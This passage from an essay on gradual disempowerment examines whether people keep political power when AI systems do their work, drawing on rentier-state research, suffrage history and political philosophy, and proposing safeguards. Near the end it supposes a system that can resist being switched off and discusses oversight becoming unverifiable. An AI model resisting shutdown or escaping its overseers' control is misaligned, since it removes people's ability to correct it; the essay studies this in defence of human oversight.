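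Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion, and they expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. Jedlička is right that this leaves out a lot, but he aims to show that more futures are possible, not that resistance would succeed. Resistance would probably work best early, while workers can still strike and officials can still refuse orders.

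Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by what AI can do. They see existing institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an office might automate simple claims quickly but take many years to change its appeals, laws and staff.

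That would give people more time to act. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues could still apply, because it is about a gradual process. A slow loss may even be harder to oppose, because no single step seems worth a strike. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against protecting existing arrangements for their own sake, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A country that used the extra time only to delay automation would be no better prepared when that time ran out.

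### Whether rights follow usefulness

Oil-rich states provide a partial test of the idea that governments respect people because they need them. In what political scientists call a rentier state, the government relies on income such as oil revenue and has little need to tax its citizens. If dependence on citizens produces democracy, such a government should become more democratic as its oil runs low.

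*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after production peaked, 33 were more democratic. Many countries became more democratic in the same period for other reasons, so the researchers also compared the 36 with the overall trend. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to that trend, and by about 20 points among larger producers.

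Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed the link between oil and authoritarian rule. Comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead, since they may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil undermined democracy. In *The big oil change* (2014), Andersen and Ross re-examined the same data and models. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. They argue that this changed because governments in developing countries only gained control of the oil income in the 1970s.

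If that explanation is right, who receives the income matters as much as where it comes from. A government that owned the machines would resemble an oil state after 1980. One that had to tax many separate owners would still have to bargain with those owners, though they might not be ordinary citizens. The evidence also mostly concerns whether autocracies become democratic, and there is less evidence on whether established democracies would decay. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one.

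War is the other common example. John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue in *Forged Through Fire* (2017) that rulers who needed large armies often had to grant rights to the men who filled them. Britain gave nearly all adult men the vote in 1918, after two years of conscription. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

This pattern has many exceptions. Britain's 1918 law gave the vote only to women aged 30 or over, which excluded many of the young women who had made shells during the war. French women also did war work but did not get the vote until 1944. Women in New Zealand had won it in 1893 without a war. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, and many from the South still could not vote twenty years later.

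Adam Przeworski (2009) compared the history of voting rights across many countries. He concluded that poorer men usually won the vote by threatening unrest, while women usually gained it because political parties were competing for new supporters. Machines could weaken threats of unrest by helping governments predict and suppress it. Parties can still compete for the votes of people who are no longer useful, but only if elections are honest.

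Being useful has never been enough on its own to give people political power. Work gives people power mainly when they can refuse to do it. Plantation owners depended on enslaved workers and gave them no rights. In Qatar, foreigners make up nearly nine in ten residents and do most of the work, but they have far fewer rights than citizens.

Children gained many of their rights as they became less economically useful. In *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), the sociologist Viviana Zelizer described how, between about 1870 and 1930, American children went from contributing to the family income to costing their parents money, while adults came to value them more. Every member of the United Nations except the United States has since ratified the 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child. But governments also had reason to protect children as future educated workers and soldiers, and children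 have parents who can vote. The rights children gained are mostly rights to protection and care, which leave the important decisions to adults. A society could likewise treat all its members kindly without letting them make the important decisions.

Disabled people won rights that gave them more power. In April 1977, about 150 disabled people and their supporters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, demanding that the government put a law against discrimination into effect. The government signed the regulations before they left. The protesters had not made themselves economically necessary, although campaigners for later disability laws argued that those laws would let more disabled people work.

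By August 1941, the Nazi government had killed about 70,000 disabled people in gas chambers, after years of propaganda about what they cost the nation. It halted that programme after public protests, including a sermon by the Catholic bishop Clemens von Galen, though it went on killing disabled people by other means. The government had reason to worry about the protests because it needed public support for the war.

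People whom nobody needs can therefore win rights and keep them, but they have often relied on allies whose cooperation the government needed. Externalised judgment, combined with the automation of other work, could leave almost everyone without such allies. Retired people are a more encouraging example. Many have great political influence without working, because they vote in large numbers and governments can lose elections. People don't have to be useful to have power over a government if votes can still remove it.

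### Whether wise and kind rule would be enough

Suppose a machine ruled well, consulting everyone, making fewer mistakes than any parliament and never mistreating anybody. It is not obvious that people would still have reason to complain.

The philosopher Joseph Raz makes the best case for accepting such a ruler, though he was writing about human authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally justified when obeying it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than they would by deciding for themselves. A driver already has a reason to avoid collisions, and she will avoid more of them by obeying traffic lights than by judging every junction. The red light replaces her judgment about whether to go. By the same reasoning, the benefit system could have authority over an official about whether a file meets the 50-metre test, because the official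 already has a reason to pay the right people.

Raz made an exception for matters where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a husband or a religion is a plausible example. A designer who wants to protect political decisions has to extend this exception from individuals to communities, so that citizens may decide what a disability benefit is for even if a machine would choose a better purpose. Citizens also have to decide how far the exception extends, because otherwise the machine would set the limits of its own authority.

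Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out another limit. On Raz's view, people need not understand an authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its record. They can do this with election forecasts, but it would be much harder with a thirty-year pension plan, because nobody would see how the alternatives had turned out.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund argues that knowing better does not by itself give someone the right to rule. His reply to the expert is, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor can be right that a patient should stop smoking without having the authority to order her to. Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. He thinks rule by the best educated fails this test, because people could reasonably suspect the educated of sharing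 biases that nobody has yet identified.

A machine would avoid part of this objection, since it would not place one group of citizens above another. But people could reasonably have the same suspicion about whoever trained it. Raz's defenders can also reply that the doctor example is about a matter the patient should decide for herself, and that Raz already allows for such cases. Estlund's argument is stronger when the decision binds people who disagree with it, as a law does, because they are not free to ignore it.

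Philip Pettit would object to a machine ruler even if everyone agreed that it governed well. In *Republicanism* (1997), he defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with you. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but his good treatment depends on the master's mood, so the slave has reason to flatter him. A claimant whose payments arrive every month from a system she cannot challenge is in a similar position, and she might hesitate to criticise it.

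Even if a well-built machine had no moods and people did not need to flatter it, they would still lack control over it, and its owners or its next version might treat them worse. Thomas Simpson (2017) has argued that Pettit's standard is impossible to meet because enough people acting together could always overpower any protection. But a claimant who can appeal, vote and join a protest is less exposed to domination than one who can do none of these, so a designer can aim to reduce domination even without being able to eliminate it.

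All of these arguments imagine a single ruler. John Danaher, who welcomes the end of paid work, described a more ordinary danger in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016). Algocracy is government in which algorithms organise and constrain people's decisions. It could arise from many separate systems like the one in the benefit office, each of which improves results. Danaher thinks government is legitimate only if people can understand public decisions and take part in them, and that relying on opaque systems can prevent this. He doubted that keeping people in the process, opening the algorithms to inspection or improving human abilities would fully solve the problem.

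Rost is similarly pessimistic about a ruler far more capable than people. Elections, courts and auditors normally check power separately, so one can fail while the others still work. Rost argues that they would weaken together if the ruler's reasoning were beyond all of them, because each relies on people being able to understand what the ruler is doing. He thinks better design could limit such a ruler's scope, but that preventing domination would need new political theory. He may be too pessimistic about whether the ruler could explain its reasoning to people, since an argument can be hard to find but easy to check, though an argument for a pension plan is seldom as easy to check as a proof.

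### Safeguards that could become empty

Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. The most promising safeguards give people power that does not depend on their work.

Entrenched rights, such as the guarantee of dignity in Germany's constitution, could stop a government that no longer needs people from denying them the high rank that Waldron assigns to everyone. But the Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and assembly, and the state shot hundreds of thousands of people over the next two years. Rights protect people better when people have the means to enforce them. A constitution could also require a human officer's approval before force is used against citizens, so that someone could still refuse, as in Leipzig.

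Shared ownership of capital would give people an income without wages. A public fund could hold the capital for everyone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The state could instead give each person shares. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in 1992, but many quickly sold them for very little, which helped a few buyers acquire whole industries. Shares that people hold individually but cannot sell would avoid both problems, especially if they carried votes in the companies.

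Ownership can still lose its value as a source of power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose citizens own 40 of a country's 100 units of capital, and all capital earns 10% a year. The citizens spend everything they earn, while the other owners reinvest everything. After twenty years, the others' capital has grown from 60 units to about 404 and the citizens' is still 40, so the citizens' share has fallen from 40% to 9%. Their income has not fallen, so they might not object. A fund that reinvested part of the citizens' earnings would slow the decline in their share.

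Citizens' assemblies let people chosen by lot make political decisions, or at least recommendations. Nobody has to be useful, rich or well known to be picked. If 5% of adults receive disability benefit, an assembly of 100 will include five of them on average, and there is less than a 1% chance that it will include none. In 2017, Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens recommended allowing abortion, and two-thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. Members also practise weighing a hard question and defending an answer.

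An assembly has no real power if a government can ignore it. In 2019, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly of 150 people "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them. An assembly could also lose its independence if one AI system wrote all its briefing papers, because members might debate freely but consider only the options the system had chosen. Members should be able to call their own witnesses and commission a second briefing from a separate supplier, and parliament should have to vote on their proposals.

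The most important safeguard is for people to keep the power to set a system's aims and to remove it. This power would belong with the decisions that Engin and colleagues place in the non-delegable core. Citizens or their representatives would decide what the benefit is for and how much worse a wrongful refusal is than a wrongful payment. The aims would have to be specific, because a system told only to "promote welfare" would have to decide what welfare is.

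Rost argues that the power of dismissal is real only if it belongs to identifiable human institutions that can use it with the abilities they already have. Engineers must also build the system so that it can be shut down, because a legal right to switch it off is no help if the system can resist. Engin and colleagues similarly warn that a government's authority over its systems can be "formally asserted and practically unverifiable". Regular shutdowns would provide some evidence that this authority was real.

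People must also be able to manage without the system. The benefit office makes 800 mistakes a year with it. If officials have kept in practice, removing it raises the total to 1,200. If they have not and their error rate is 20%, removing it raises the total to 2,000, and a minister would have to defend 1,200 extra mistakes to use her legal power. If using that power always did too much harm, it could fade, as the British crown's power to refuse assent to bills did. A second system from another supplier would reduce the harm, but people would still depend on machines.

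| Safeguard | How it could become empty | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenched rights | Nobody enforces them against the government | Courts stop ruling against the government, or it ignores them when they do |
| Shared ownership of capital | The government cuts the dividend, people sell, or other owners outgrow them | Citizens' share of capital falls while their incomes hold steady |
| Citizens' assemblies | The government ignores them, or one system frames every question | Recommendations rarely change a law, or never depart from the briefing |
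| Power to set aims and dismiss the system | Nobody can manage without the system or tell whether it obeys | Officials keep postponing the yearly shutdown |

Any of these safeguards could make a country slower or poorer than a rival without it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to tempt governments and companies to evade them, and think lasting protection would require countries to cooperate. People also have more to bargain with now than they may have later. While a government still needs their taxes and labour, they can demand shares, votes and an off switch that works in return.
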